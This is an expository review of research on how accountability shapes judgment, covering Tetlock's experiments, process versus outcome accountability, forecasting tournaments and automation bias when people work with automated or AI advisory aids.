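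Tetlock's theory assumes that people avoid mental effort when they can. Someone who knows what the audience thinks, and has not yet taken a position, can simply agree with the audience, which is conformity. Someone who doesn't know what the audience thinks can't do this, so they look for flaws in their own view before anyone else can point them out. Tetlock calls this preemptive self-criticism. Someone who has already taken a position would look weak if they abandoned it, so they concentrate on finding reasons why they were right, which is defensive bolstering.

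### Four policies and a recorded conversation

In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) looked for all three responses in one experiment. The 325 participants gave their opinions on affirmative action quotas, tuition at the University of California, a freeze on new American and Soviet nuclear weapons, and the death penalty. They rated each policy on three seven-point scales, such as foolish to wise, and had five minutes per issue to write down their thoughts.

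One group answered anonymously. The others expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a recorded conversation. Some knew nothing about this partner, while others heard that the partner was consistently liberal or conservative. The partner would see their ratings, but the experimenter promised to keep their written thoughts confidential, so participants had little reason to write anything to impress the partner.

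Half of each group wrote their thoughts before rating the policies and half did so afterwards, which made eight groups of about 40 people. Everyone knew from the start whether they would have an audience.

Two coders then scored the thoughts for "integrative complexity" on a scale from 1 to 7. The score depends on whether the writer sees more than one side of an issue and whether they connect the sides. Someone who called the death penalty barbaric and could not understand why anyone disagreed scored 1. Someone who was torn between the horror of some crimes and the risk of executing an innocent person scored 3, because they did not connect the two concerns. A score of 5 went to someone who explained why victims and criminals see the matter differently, and then supported execution only for especially vicious crimes where there was no doubt about guilt. Nobody scored 7. People on either side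 of an issue could score high or low, and the score does not measure whether they were right.

The averages were as follows, with higher numbers for opinions meaning more liberal ones:

| Audience | Complexity, thoughts written first | Complexity, opinion stated first | Opinion, thoughts written first | Opinion, stated first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
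| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

### Conformity took some thought

Among people who wrote their thoughts first, those who expected to meet a liberal gave opinions 0.69 points more liberal than the anonymous group, and those who expected to meet a conservative gave opinions 0.43 points more conservative. The shift to the right may have been smaller because most participants were liberal. They listed 2.7 times as many liberal thoughts as conservative ones.

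People who rated the policies straight away hardly conformed. Their opinions differed by only 0.04 points between the liberal and the conservative audience, although they knew just as much about whom they would meet. Tetlock and colleagues had expected people to conform almost automatically, whether or not they had time to think. They concluded instead that people who had time to think had used it to imagine how their partner saw the issue, and had adopted part of that view. When the researchers adjusted for the number of liberal and conservative thoughts people had written, the shifts became smaller but did not disappear.

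In an interview with Beck (2017), Tetlock described temporary conformity as "elastic-band shifts", in which people move towards an audience's view and return to their own once the audience has gone. At other times, he said, people drift towards the prevailing view without noticing. The 1989 experiment recorded each opinion only once, so it can't show which kind of shift occurred.

### The same audience, before and after taking a position

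The effect of timing was clearest among people who expected to justify their views to an unknown audience. Those who wrote their thoughts before rating the policies scored 2.05 for complexity, compared with 1.56 in the anonymous group. Those who rated the policies first scored 1.39, compared with 1.64 for anonymous people who did the same. Expecting to face this audience therefore made people's thinking more complex if they had not yet taken a position, and simpler if they had.

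These differences are all near the bottom of the scale. If every answer had scored either 1 or 3, an average of 1.56 would mean that 28% of answers recognised a second side, and an average of 2.05 would mean that just over half did. After people had stated an opinion, the figure for the unknown audience would be about 20%. So accountability made many more people notice another side, but few of them worked out how the two sides fitted together.

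Taking a position did not by itself simplify people's thinking, since the anonymous group scored about the same in either order. Bolstering required both a commitment and an audience. The evidence for bolstering is strong for the unknown and liberal audiences and weaker for the conservative one. Tetlock and colleagues report a p value of .05 for the conservative audience, but their F of 2.70 corresponds to about .10 on the usual two-sided test.

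The three responses also overlapped somewhat. Before stating an opinion, anonymous people wrote 82% of their thoughts in support of the side they mentioned most. The share was 75% for people with an unknown audience and 74% for those with a conservative audience. Those expecting to meet a conservative were mostly liberal, so they had to think about the other side whether they meant to agree or to argue.

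### When accountability improves thinking

Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the research in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* and concluded that only certain kinds of accountability make people think harder and more self-critically. People must learn that they are accountable before they form an opinion, and they must not know what the audience thinks. The audience should also care about accuracy, be reasonably well informed, have a legitimate reason for asking, and be interested in how people reached their judgment, not only in the result.

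The timing of accountability matters partly because of bolstering and partly because people can't go back and pay more attention to evidence they have already skimmed. In Tetlock's 1983 murder-trial experiment, participants tended to give too much weight to whatever they read first. Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of Tetlock's work, reports that accountability made people in that study more vigilant only if they knew about it before seeing the evidence.

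The conditions about the audience all remove ways of satisfying it without finding the right answer. People who know the audience's views can agree with them. If the audience cares more about loyalty than accuracy, people can be loyal, and if it knows little about the subject, a plausible reason will do as well as a good one. Legitimacy matters for a different reason, which is that someone who thinks the questioner has no business asking may put more effort into resenting the question than answering it.

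Officials rarely work under all these conditions. The refugee official who must answer to a parliamentary committee usually knows which parties sit on it and what they have said about migration. City Ethics' *Summer Reading*, which discusses the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's account of this research, adds that Tetlock's experiments involved no self-interest, strong emotions or politicians.

Even the right kind of accountability helps only with some errors. According to *Misplaced Intuitions in Interventions to Reduce Attractiveness-Based Discrimination*, it reduces bias that comes from neglecting relevant information or not attending to one's own reasoning. That would explain why accountability reduced the influence of first impressions in Tetlock's murder-trial study, since people only had to take the later evidence seriously. Accountability should do little for someone who doesn't know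 how to solve the problem, and the large bonuses in Nairobi had a similar limit.

### More attention to everything

Thinking harder can also make judgments worse. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, asked 160 undergraduates to predict the grade average of a student called Robert. Some learned only how many hours a week Robert studied (3 or 31). Others also learned irrelevant details, such as that he was cheerful, played tennis or racquetball a few times a month, and had never dated anyone for longer than two months. At least 80% of people in a pretest had judged each detail useless for predicting grades. The experimenters told participants that an average student had a grade of about 3.0, and to predict this if they found the information unhelpful.

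Half of the participants answered confidentially. The other half knew before they read anything that they would have to take part in a recorded interview about how they had used the information. A second task asked how likely it was, on an 11-point scale, that a psychotherapy patient called David was a child abuser. These figures show how far people's predictions were from the average on each task:

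| | Useful information only | With irrelevant details | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grades, not accountable | 0.575 | 0.315 | 45% |
| Grades, accountable | 0.62 | 0.11 | 82% |
| Child abuse, not accountable | 2.35 | 1.45 | 38% |
| Child abuse, accountable | 2.55 | 0.45 | 82% |

Irrelevant details should not have changed the predictions, but they nearly halved the influence of Robert's study hours on people who were not accountable and almost eliminated it for people who were.

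The written thoughts show that this happened because people who expected an interview tried to find a use for everything they had read. One participant took Robert's short relationships as a sign of emotional instability and expected this to harm his grades. Another decided that a cheerful student must be superficial, and a third thought that someone who played sports must have a lot of energy.

Accountable people responded more than others to both good and worthless evidence, and were no better at telling them apart. When they had only the useful information, their predictions were no more cautious than other people's. When they also received additional good reasons for an extreme prediction, such as that a hard-working Robert enjoyed his courses, they made more extreme predictions than the others (0.78 against 0.67 for grades, and 3.65 against 2.65 for child abuse). These results count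 against the simpler explanation that accountable people were being cautious because a prediction near the average is easy to defend.

Each figure in the table is based on a small group of 20 people, and the extra effect of accountability was only moderately significant on each task. The two tasks gave similar results, which makes chance a less likely explanation, although the same people did both.

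### Regulators and court judges

*Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* reviews 266 experiments published between 1970 and 2016 and finds that accountability has many desirable effects on individual decisions, but warns that the results do not always carry over to public administration. According to *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes*, 83% of such research was done in laboratories and 73% used mostly students, who tend to respond more strongly to accountability than professionals do.

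That article describes a Dutch attempt to repeat Tetlock's murder-trial experiment in a more realistic form. Participants judged how likely it was that the head of a bankrupt semi-public organisation had mismanaged it. They read 18 pieces of evidence, half of them incriminating, under time pressure and without taking notes. The researchers tested 86 students, 77 professional regulators, and finally 85 court judges and other legal professionals.

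Accountability had no effect on the students or the regulators. The researchers had mentioned it among other information, and some participants had missed or disregarded it. For the legal professionals, they instead set a clear expectation of having to explain the judgment face to face to peers and professors. Those who expected this remembered more of the arguments correctly (p = .008) and made fewer mistakes about the evidence (p = .027), but they were no more likely to weigh the arguments against each other instead of just listing them.

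Weighing arguments against each other is the closest thing in this experiment to Tetlock's integrative complexity, so the results confirm that accountability makes people more attentive but not that it makes their reasoning more complex. The positive results need confirmation too, because the researchers strengthened the accountability only after two samples had shown no effect. Those failed attempts suggest that an organisation might change nothing by adding a sentence to its instructions saying that someone may review the decision.

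Some other recent results are negative. *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* found that accountability did not significantly improve moral judgments. It also cites a meta-analysis in which accountability alone did not strongly motivate people to perform better.

### What the three responses would mean for advice

There was no advisor in any of these experiments, so applying them to advice is a matter of inference. The first step is to treat an advisor's estimate as one more piece of information that a judge can examine, adopt or argue against. The next is to ask which response the judge's situation should produce, and how it would affect the weight of advice:

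| Situation of the accountable judge | Weight on good advice | Weight on bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Has already announced an estimate | Low | Low |
| Has not, doesn't know the audience's views, and can spot bad advice | High | Low |
| Has not, doesn't know the audience's views, and can't spot bad advice | High | High |
| Knows that superiors favour the AI system | High | High |

A judge who has announced an estimate will probably defend it. If the refugee official has told the minister to expect 100,000 people, the AI system's forecast of 160,000 implies that the official was wrong, so the official will look for reasons to reject it. This would look like ordinary egocentric discounting, but explaining the forecast might not reduce it, because an official defending a public position might treat the explanation as a list of points to rebut.

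An official who has said nothing and doesn't know what the minister thinks can be expected to examine both figures. This leads to selective reliance only if the official can tell what matters. Tetlock and Boettger's participants were motivated to think carefully but still used worthless details. An accountable official might similarly find reasons to take a bad forecast seriously, and so give more weight to both good and bad advice.

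If the official knows that superiors favour the AI system, the theory predicts that the official will follow it. The official might also sincerely come to find the system's forecast convincing, and continue to use it when nobody is watching. The participants in 1989 conformed only when they had time to think, and the thoughts they wrote down accounted for part of the shift. *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment with professionals from several advertising agencies, found that accountability could lead them to stress information acceptable to the people they answered to, which was not always the most accurate.

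The last two rows of the table are the same, so the weights alone can't show whether an official is conforming or failing to spot bad advice. An experimenter could tell some officials that their superiors favour the system and others that their superiors distrust it. Conformity would then produce different weights in the two groups.

Audiences may also disagree. If a minister trusts the AI system and the parliamentary committee distrusts it, the official can't conform to both. Green and colleagues (2000), in *Coping with accountability cross-pressures*, studied easy ways out, such as passing the decision to someone else or putting it off, as well as effortful searches for a compromise. Aleksovska and Schillemans (2022), in *Dissecting multiple accountabilities*, gave 270 Dutch regulators a realistic scenario and found that conflicting demands affected how likely they were to seek help and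 to procrastinate. The conflict mattered more than the number of audiences. An official facing such a conflict might ask for another forecast mainly to delay the decision.

All of this assumes that people feel the decision is theirs. *Psychological pathways to responsible generative AI decision-making among teachers* (2026) argues that this feeling can weaken when teachers can say the model suggested the decision and nobody has settled who should check it. Experiments with automated aids have tested whether accountability still works in such cases.

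### The first estimate as a commitment

A possible flaw in judge-advisor experiments is that recording a first estimate may commit participants to it and so lead them to bolster it.

This is probably a small problem in ordinary experiments, because the judges are usually anonymous. Stating an opinion first did not simplify the thinking of the anonymous group in 1989. But if a researcher adds accountability to the standard design and judges expect the audience to see both estimates, a large revision may look like an admission that the first estimate was poor. The researcher might then conclude that accountability makes people reject advice, when it does so only for people who have already put an estimate on record.

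One remedy is to promise judges that nobody will see their first estimate. Another is not to ask for it. The researcher can instead give high advice to a random half of the judges and low advice to the rest, and estimate the average weight from the final answers:

average weight = (average final estimate after high advice − average after low advice) ÷ (high advice − low advice)

Suppose officials are randomly split into two halves, one shown a forecast of 160,000 and the other a forecast of 120,000. If their final estimates average 135,000 and 115,000, the average weight they give the advice is the difference between the estimates divided by the difference between the forecasts, 20,000 ÷ 40,000, or 0.5. Because of the random split, the two halves would have given similar estimates without advice, so any difference beyond chance comes from the advice. The method can't measure how much weight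 each individual gives the advice, or separate deliberate use of it from anchoring on a number seen before forming an estimate. But a researcher could use the method in two accountable groups, only one of which records a first estimate, to find out how much of the resistance to advice comes from committing to that estimate.

### A minister briefed before and after a statement

Suppose a minister expects 100,000 refugees next year because about that many came this year. The ministry's AI system forecasts 160,000. In two weeks the minister must explain the housing plan to a new committee whose views nobody knows yet.

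In one version, officials brief the minister before any public statement. The minister has no public position to defend and can't guess what the committee wants to hear, so the theory predicts self-criticism. The minister asks why next year should resemble this one, which data the forecast uses and how far off the last one was, and settles on 140,000. The weight of advice is 40,000 ÷ 60,000, or about 0.67.

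In the other version, the minister tells reporters on Monday to expect 100,000 people and receives the same briefing on Tuesday. The minister now looks for faults in the forecast and treats any weakness in the data as a reason to discount it. The final plan is for 110,000, which gives the briefing a weight of about 0.17. Tetlock and colleagues cite a similar result from a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw, in which decision makers put the most additional resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board.

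If 150,000 people arrive, the first plan is off by 10,000 and the second by 40,000. But if the AI system has counted some people twice and only 105,000 arrive, the first plan is off by 35,000 and the second by 5,000. The minister who spoke too soon would then seem to have shown good judgment, but would have rejected a correct forecast just as stubbornly.

The officials also learn the minister's view from Monday's statement. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a chapter on intelligence agencies, warn that analysts who depend too heavily on politicians' approval may fear telling them anything unwelcome. The ministry's officials may likewise start to stress the forecast's uncertainty, or leave the forecast out of the summary. The minister would then be defending the figure of 100,000 against advice that officials had already softened to fit it.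 To avoid this, the ministry could have the officials write down their forecast before the minister names a figure, even in private.

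## Answering for the reasoning or for the result

What people must answer for matters, as well as whom they answer to. The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) breaks accountability down into who must answer to whom, for what, under which rules and with what consequences. Tetlock's experiments with known and unknown audiences were about whom people answer to. What they answer for can be either their reasoning or the result. Under process accountability, people must justify how they reached a decision, and nobody blames them for a bad outcome if their reasoning was sound. Under outcome accountability, they are judged only on the outcome.

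Many psychologists who study judgment have recommended process accountability because most early experiments favoured it. A much larger experiment has since favoured outcome accountability.

### Guessing attitudes

In an early comparison, Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) asked participants for probability judgments about other people's attitudes. According to *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014), one group expected an interview about how they had made their judgments, while the other could earn a bonus for accuracy. The group that expected an interview was better calibrated, meaning that things they called 70% likely turned out to be true closer to 70% of the time. De Langhe's doctoral thesis, *Contingencies* (2011), adds that their judgments were more consistent. Neither summary gives the number of participants or the size of the difference.

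Calibration is only part of good judgment. If 2% of banks fail each year, an official who gives every bank a 2% chance of failing is perfectly calibrated but hasn't identified which banks are in trouble.

Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter, who already wants to hit the ball and learns nothing from the shout about how to do it. Another explanation is stress. People who answer for results they can't control may become too anxious to think flexibly, whereas knowing that a sound procedure will protect them lets people concentrate on the task.

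### Predicting which phones would sell

De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga tested whether process accountability helps with every kind of task. In their first experiment, 131 students predicted how popular various mobile phones would be with elderly customers, on a scale from 0 to 8. The phones differed in colour, shape and number of buttons. The students made 120 predictions and learned the correct score after each one.

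The researchers told half of the students that they would be evaluated on their strategy, not their accuracy, and would have to justify this strategy in an interview. They told the other half that only accuracy would count. All the students signed a form allowing the researchers to show their evaluations to other participants and instructors.

For some students, each feature had a separate effect. One added 3 points to a phone's popularity, another added 2 and the third added 1. For others, the features mattered only in combination. A phone with all three features scored about 1, as did a phone with none, but a phone with just the first feature scored about 7. Knowing whether a phone had any single feature didn't help these students predict its score, so they had to remember the score for each combination of features. All the scores included a small random element.

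Process accountability helped with the separate effects. A second experiment used both kinds of task again, and a third used only separate effects, this time with four features. These are the average errors on the tasks with separate effects (the figures for the first experiment follow from the reported regression):

| Experiment | Students in the experiment | Scale | Answering for strategy | Answering for accuracy |
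|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 131 | 0 to 8 | about 1.27 | about 1.47 |
| 2 | 87 | 0 to 10 | 2.46 | 2.73 |
| 3 | 86 | 0 to 10 | 1.38 | 1.71 |

The differences are 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations, which is fairly large for a change of instructions. In the second experiment, students with low scores on a test of analytical reasoning benefited, while students with high scores did equally well under either instruction. Having to explain a strategy seems to have made people work out rules that better reasoners would have worked out anyway.

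When the features mattered only in combination, the type of accountability made no detectable difference. Patil and colleagues write that outcome accountability improved performance on these tasks, but De Langhe found only a tiny difference in that direction, which could easily be due to chance. The first experiment ruled out a benefit of process accountability as large as the one seen when the features had separate effects, but it did not rule out a benefit half that size.

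Bank failures may well resemble the harder task. Deposits that customers can withdraw overnight pose little risk to a bank with plenty of cash, but they can ruin one that has put its money into long-term bonds. An official who must explain an estimate may list a bank's strengths and weaknesses one by one and miss the combination that matters.

Even the benefit on simple tasks is uncertain. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* reports two later experiments, one with each kind of task, which tested whether process accountability makes people rely on rules instead of remembered cases and found that it did not. The data are published as *Justification in judgment*.

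Patil and colleagues also doubt that such experiments apply to organisations. Participants usually don't know which procedure the researchers consider good, so they think broadly, as people do when they face an audience whose views they don't know. Employees often know exactly which procedure their superiors approve of and can follow it. Participants may also feel that an interviewer respects what they think, but not feel this when offered a bonus for accuracy, so friendlier treatment could explain some of the benefit.

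### Ten months of geopolitical forecasts

Chang, Atanasov, Patil, Mellers and Tetlock (2017) avoided some of these problems by giving people an explicit procedure and following them for ten months, from August 2014 to June 2015. The 1,850 participants were in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a research agency of the US intelligence community. They could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015, and could update their answers at any time.

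Everyone first took a 90-minute course in forecasting. It taught them, for instance, to look up how often similar events had happened before and to review their past mistakes. The researchers then randomly assigned about 600 people to each of three conditions:

- People in the outcome group received scores for accuracy, and could use any method they liked.
- People in the process group received a monthly score for how they worked. Half of it depended on what they did, such as how often they updated their forecasts and how many links they put in their explanations. The other half came from forecasters outside the experiment, who rated how useful the explanations were and how well they applied the course.
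- People in the hybrid group received both scores, with equal weight.

The process score was based on the behaviours that had best predicted accuracy in the first three years of the tournament. Participants knew roughly how the score worked but not which behaviours counted, which made it hard to game.

The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the sum of the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible forecast scores 2. On a yes-or-no question, someone who gives a 75% chance to the outcome that then occurs scores 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125. The researchers averaged the forecasts within each group and scored the averages. The last column shows what probability a forecaster would have to give the correct answer every time to get the same score:

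| Group | Brier score of the average forecast | Equivalent probability for the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.277 | 63% |
| Hybrid | 0.297 | 61% |
| Process | 0.330 | 59% |

The gap between the outcome and process groups was 0.23 standard deviations and very unlikely to be due to chance. It was smaller for individuals, at 0.018 points, and disappeared when the researchers used the plain difference between forecast and result instead of the squared difference. Individuals in the two groups were about equally accurate on early questions, but the outcome group was more accurate on later ones. The researchers suggest that people in the outcome group were freer to experiment and learn what worked.

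However, the groups also received different information. People in the outcome group got an accuracy score whenever one of their questions closed, about three times a month. People in the process group learned what had happened but did not get a detailed breakdown of their accuracy until the tournament ended. The outcome group may have improved because its members could see their scores, whether or not they were held accountable for them. In the phone experiments, both groups received the same feedback, and outcome accountability had no advantage.

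The same problem affects the comparison with people who were not accountable at all, whose average forecasts scored 0.41, because they had received neither the training nor any feedback. The training made little difference in another comparison, but the lack of feedback could explain much of the gap.

Outcome accountability may not help with every difficult forecast either. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a dissertation supervised by Tetlock, concludes that accountability in general did not improve performance on highly random or politically charged tasks and sometimes worsened it, although certain types helped in some contexts.

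### A 30% chance that a bank fails

Suppose two officials at a financial regulator, Ana and Ben, each think that a bank has a 10% chance of failing within a year. An AI system puts the chance at 30%. Ana must explain to her superiors how much weight she gave the AI estimate, while Ben's superiors will judge him only by whether the bank fails.

Ana has a reason to find out how many banks with similar ratings failed in the past, and whether she has any information that the system lacks. Perhaps the system's record is good, but she has just learned that the bank's owners have promised it more capital. She settles on 25%, which gives the advice a weight of 0.75 (15 ÷ 20), and writes down why. If the bank fails, her superiors can see that 25% was a reasonable estimate. But she gains nothing from an insight that she can't put into words, or from checking whether her method works.

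Whether Ben has a reason to adopt the AI estimate depends on how his superiors score him. Suppose they use the Brier score, where lower is better, and the AI's estimate of 30% is correct. Sticking to 10% will give Ben a score of 0.02 if the bank survives and 1.62 if it fails, or 0.50 on average. Adopting the AI estimate will give him 0.18 or 0.98, or 0.42 on average, so he should adopt it. But the bank has a 70% chance of surviving, and if it does, he would have scored better by ignoring the advice.

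One bank therefore tells his superiors very little about his judgment. If they compare an official who always says 10% with one who always says 30%, for banks that each have a 30% chance of failing, these are the chances that the more accurate official comes out ahead:

| Number of banks | The official who says 30% scores better | Tie | The official who says 10% scores better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0% | 70% |
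| 10 | 62% | 23% | 15% |
| 50 | 92% | 4% | 4% |

The table assumes that the banks fail independently. In a financial crisis many fail together, so fifty banks in the same crisis provide much less information than fifty independent ones would.

Outcome accountability can damage judgment when luck plays a large part, because it rewards people who were lucky, and they may learn the wrong lesson. If the bank survives, Ben may conclude that he was right to ignore the AI system and ignore it again. Forecasters in the tournament had dozens of results to help them correct such mistakes, but an official may see only one or two bank failures in a career.

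Few superiors use Brier scores. They are more likely to ask why Ben didn't warn them, or why he raised a false alarm. If they blame him ten times as much for an unexpected failure as for a false alarm, he can minimize blame by warning them whenever the chance of failure is above 9% (1 ÷ 11). If a false alarm then causes a run on a healthy bank, and they start to blame him three times as much for a false alarm as for an unexpected failure, he should warn them only when the chance is above 75%. He would therefore report a 30% chance of failure one year but not the next, even if nothing about the bank he was assessing had changed.

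Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, call a similar pattern "accountability ping-pong". Politicians expect intelligence agencies to predict events that may be unpredictable, and blame them for missing threats but also for warning of threats that don't materialise. The agencies respond with mostly symbolic reforms. Tetlock and Mellers want the political parties to agree on performance measures open enough to show that nobody has slanted the estimates.

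### When the procedure is wrong

Ana's arrangement has a different weakness. Suppose the regulator's manual tells staff to adopt the AI estimate unless they can document a reason not to. Ana can then write 30% and cite the manual, and she will have followed the procedure whether the bank fails or survives. Patil and colleagues describe the worry that process accountability can become a ritual in which employees excuse poor results by pointing to best practice.

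Those who favour outcome accountability reply that people can detect a bad procedure only from its outcomes. Suppose the AI system was developed when interest rates were low and now underestimates the risk of bank failure. Ana could write an excellent justification for every estimate without anyone noticing the error. But if the system gives 50 banks a 30% chance of failing, 15 should fail, give or take three or four. If 28 fail, the system is almost certainly wrong, unless a common shock brought many of them down together.

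Supporters of outcome accountability also argue that it pushes people to find better methods than the approved one. Patil and colleagues interpret the honours experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen this way, although its participants could not have found a better method than the formula. In *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017) warn that people in a changing environment can stick too closely to the rules or stray too far from them.

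Explanations are useful in themselves, because colleagues can learn from them. In the tournament, reading an explanation from the process group led people to change a forecast 10.6% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the outcome group. These changes made forecasts more accurate 85% of the time, but those prompted by the process group's explanations improved accuracy no more than those prompted by the outcome group's. Ana's superiors may therefore find her memo more convincing than one from Ben, even if it is no more accurate.

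A regulator could use both, judging an official's handling of a single bank by the reasoning behind it and using the results for many banks to check the AI system and the manual. The tournament's hybrid group is encouraging, since its members were about as accurate individually as the outcome group's, and their explanations were almost as persuasive as the process group's (9.9%).

### No test yet with AI advice

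Participants in these three comparisons received no estimate from an advisor, human or AI. No published experiment from 2024 to 2026 seems to have varied process and outcome accountability with AI advice, so whether the findings apply to officials like Ana and Ben is untested.

The closest study is *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, a registered trial that began in October 2025 and is due to end in December 2027. Participants predict demand for a product from two figures, with or without an AI tool. The researchers vary how much participants trust the tool and whether they are accountable for its errors, but they don't compare answering for the reasoning with answering for the result. An experiment that made this comparison would have to give both groups the same feedback on their accuracy to avoid the tournament's problem. It would also need some wrong AI estimates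 to measure selective reliance.

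## Making people answerable for errors made with an automated aid

In the 1990s, as aircraft cockpits gained more computers that planned routes and warned of faults, psychologists began to test whether accountability could keep people alert to the computers' mistakes. They were worried about automation bias, the tendency to rely on what a machine reports instead of looking for other information. It leads to omission errors, where people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, and commission errors, where they follow a wrong instruction from the machine, either without checking it or despite better information.

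Suppose a ministry has an AI system that alerts staff to unusual numbers of people at border crossings. An official makes an omission error if they overlook a surge because the system sent no alert. They make a commission error if they send tents to a crossing after a false alert, even though local staff report a quiet week.

### A cockpit on a computer screen

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes a task that resembles monitoring an airliner. Participants use a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which takes most of their attention. They also watch four gauges and a map, and press a button when a gauge enters its red zone or the aircraft passes a marker. An automated aid announces these events and recommends what to do. In the experiment, participants knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

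Eighty students took part, half with the aid and half without, and each had to respond to 100 events. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.2 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.9 of the six wrong instructions, and only one of them followed none.

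On average, the students underestimated the aid's accuracy, thinking that 82% of its instructions were right when 94% were. They still followed about two thirds of its wrong instructions, though they could have caught these errors by glancing at the gauges or the map.

Students who had the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it. They made about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it failed. Making people ignore the aid would therefore have done more harm than good. Useful accountability would get them to check the aid against the gauges while still benefiting from its help.

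### Students who had to answer for their accuracy

In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some participants before the task that they would be accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. *Check the box!* (Kupfer and colleagues, 2023) reports that both forms reduced automation bias and that accountable participants checked the aid's recommendations more. *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) lists the experiment among those in which accountability reduced both omission and commission errors. Neither summary gives the size of the reduction.

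The extra checking is important evidence because people could also avoid commission errors by ignoring the aid. It fits Tetlock's idea that people who expect to justify themselves look for their own mistakes first. The task also made checking easy, since someone who wanted to be accurate only had to look at a gauge.

Checking doesn't prevent every commission error. Skitka describes two possible causes of these errors. People may not look at the other instruments, or they may look and still believe the machine. Kupfer and colleagues cite research in which some people checked the necessary information and still followed the wrong advice. Accountability would not help these people if it only made them check more often.

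Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) had reported similar results in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, from two groups of participants in a simulated cockpit. Participants who felt accountable for their accuracy or performance showed significantly less automation bias. This result concerns how accountable participants felt, which may differ from what the researchers had told them.

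In a later experiment, Shah and Bliss (2017, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*) gave 52 students a simulated combat task in which they identified targets with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among students who were accountable. This would fit the idea that accountability mainly protects people from bad advice, but the evidence is thin because each of the four groups had only about 13 students.

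Wilkins noticed that participants in this research may simply have been obeying the experimenter, who was usually in the room and acted as an authority figure. Wilkins had 40 people play a computer game in which they shared resources with an automated partner, with no authority figure present. Half expected an interview afterwards, while the other half heard that nobody was collecting data.

The two groups differed in how much they shared and in the scores that they and the automated partner achieved, but not significantly in the combined score or in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. An announced interview may therefore affect behaviour even when nobody in authority is watching. Alternatively, the comparison group may have stopped trying because they heard that nobody was collecting data, in which case accountability did not cause the difference.

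### Professional pilots

In *Automation bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and the same two colleagues as in the 1996 paper had professional pilots of highly computerised aircraft fly simulated flights with opportunities for both kinds of error. Imposing accountability on the pilots had no significant effect on their performance. In a further analysis, however, some pilots reported an internal sense of accountability for their performance and their use of the automation. These pilots double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors than the others.

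The researchers did not assign pilots to feel accountable, so those who did may have differed from the rest in other ways, and an airline that cultivated the feeling might not get more checking. Suppose half of all pilots are careful by temperament and check 80% of the computer's instructions, while the other half check 40%. Suppose also that three quarters of the careful pilots say they feel accountable, compared with a quarter of the others. Pilots who feel accountable will then check 70% of the instructions (0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 40%) and the rest will check 50%, even though the feeling has no effect on how much anyone checks.

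The pilots' performance could also have affected how accountable they felt. A pilot who has just caught two computer errors may feel more like someone who takes responsibility than a pilot who has missed both. And when researchers search their data after the main result has failed, they can compare pilots in many ways, and some of those comparisons will show a difference by chance. The 1996 result may have the same weaknesses, to the extent that it compares people by how accountable they felt.

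It is less clear why imposed accountability worked on participants in the 2000 study but not on these pilots. Airline pilots are already responsible for their passengers' lives, so an experimenter's instruction may add little. Participants in experiments also tend to expect to be evaluated, which Skitka and colleagues gave as one reason responsibility is hard to vary in a laboratory. If the pilots in the comparison group already felt observed, the two groups may have been almost equally accountable.

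### A legal duty and a warning about errors

Organisations often try to prevent automation bias by telling staff that they are responsible for the final decision. European data protection law gives people the right not to be subject to important decisions based solely on automated processing, so employers who use AI to rank job applicants generally need a person to review the ranking. Kupfer and colleagues tested whether reminding people of this duty makes them review the ranking properly.

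The 93 participants, mostly psychology students, played personnel staff. They chose the best five of ten applicants for a marketing job, then did the same for a job running a psychosocial facility. A dashboard rated the applicants, but for each job it overrated two and underrated a third, whose academic title it had failed to recognise. Participants could discover these errors only by opening the applicants' individual pages.

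All participants read a basic description of the dashboard. One group also read that similar systems make errors and that it was therefore essential to check the ratings. Another read that the law obliged them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would answer questions about their reasoning afterwards. These are some of the results:

| | Basic description | Warning about errors | Notice of responsibility |
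|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Seconds spent on interview transcripts, second job | 15 | 32 | 18 |
| Correct choices out of five, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Correct choices out of five, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

The warning increased checking on some measures, including the two in the table, but not on most. The notice of responsibility made no significant difference on any measure. Neither instruction improved people's choices, although those who had read the warning had a higher opinion of their own choices than those given the basic description had of theirs.

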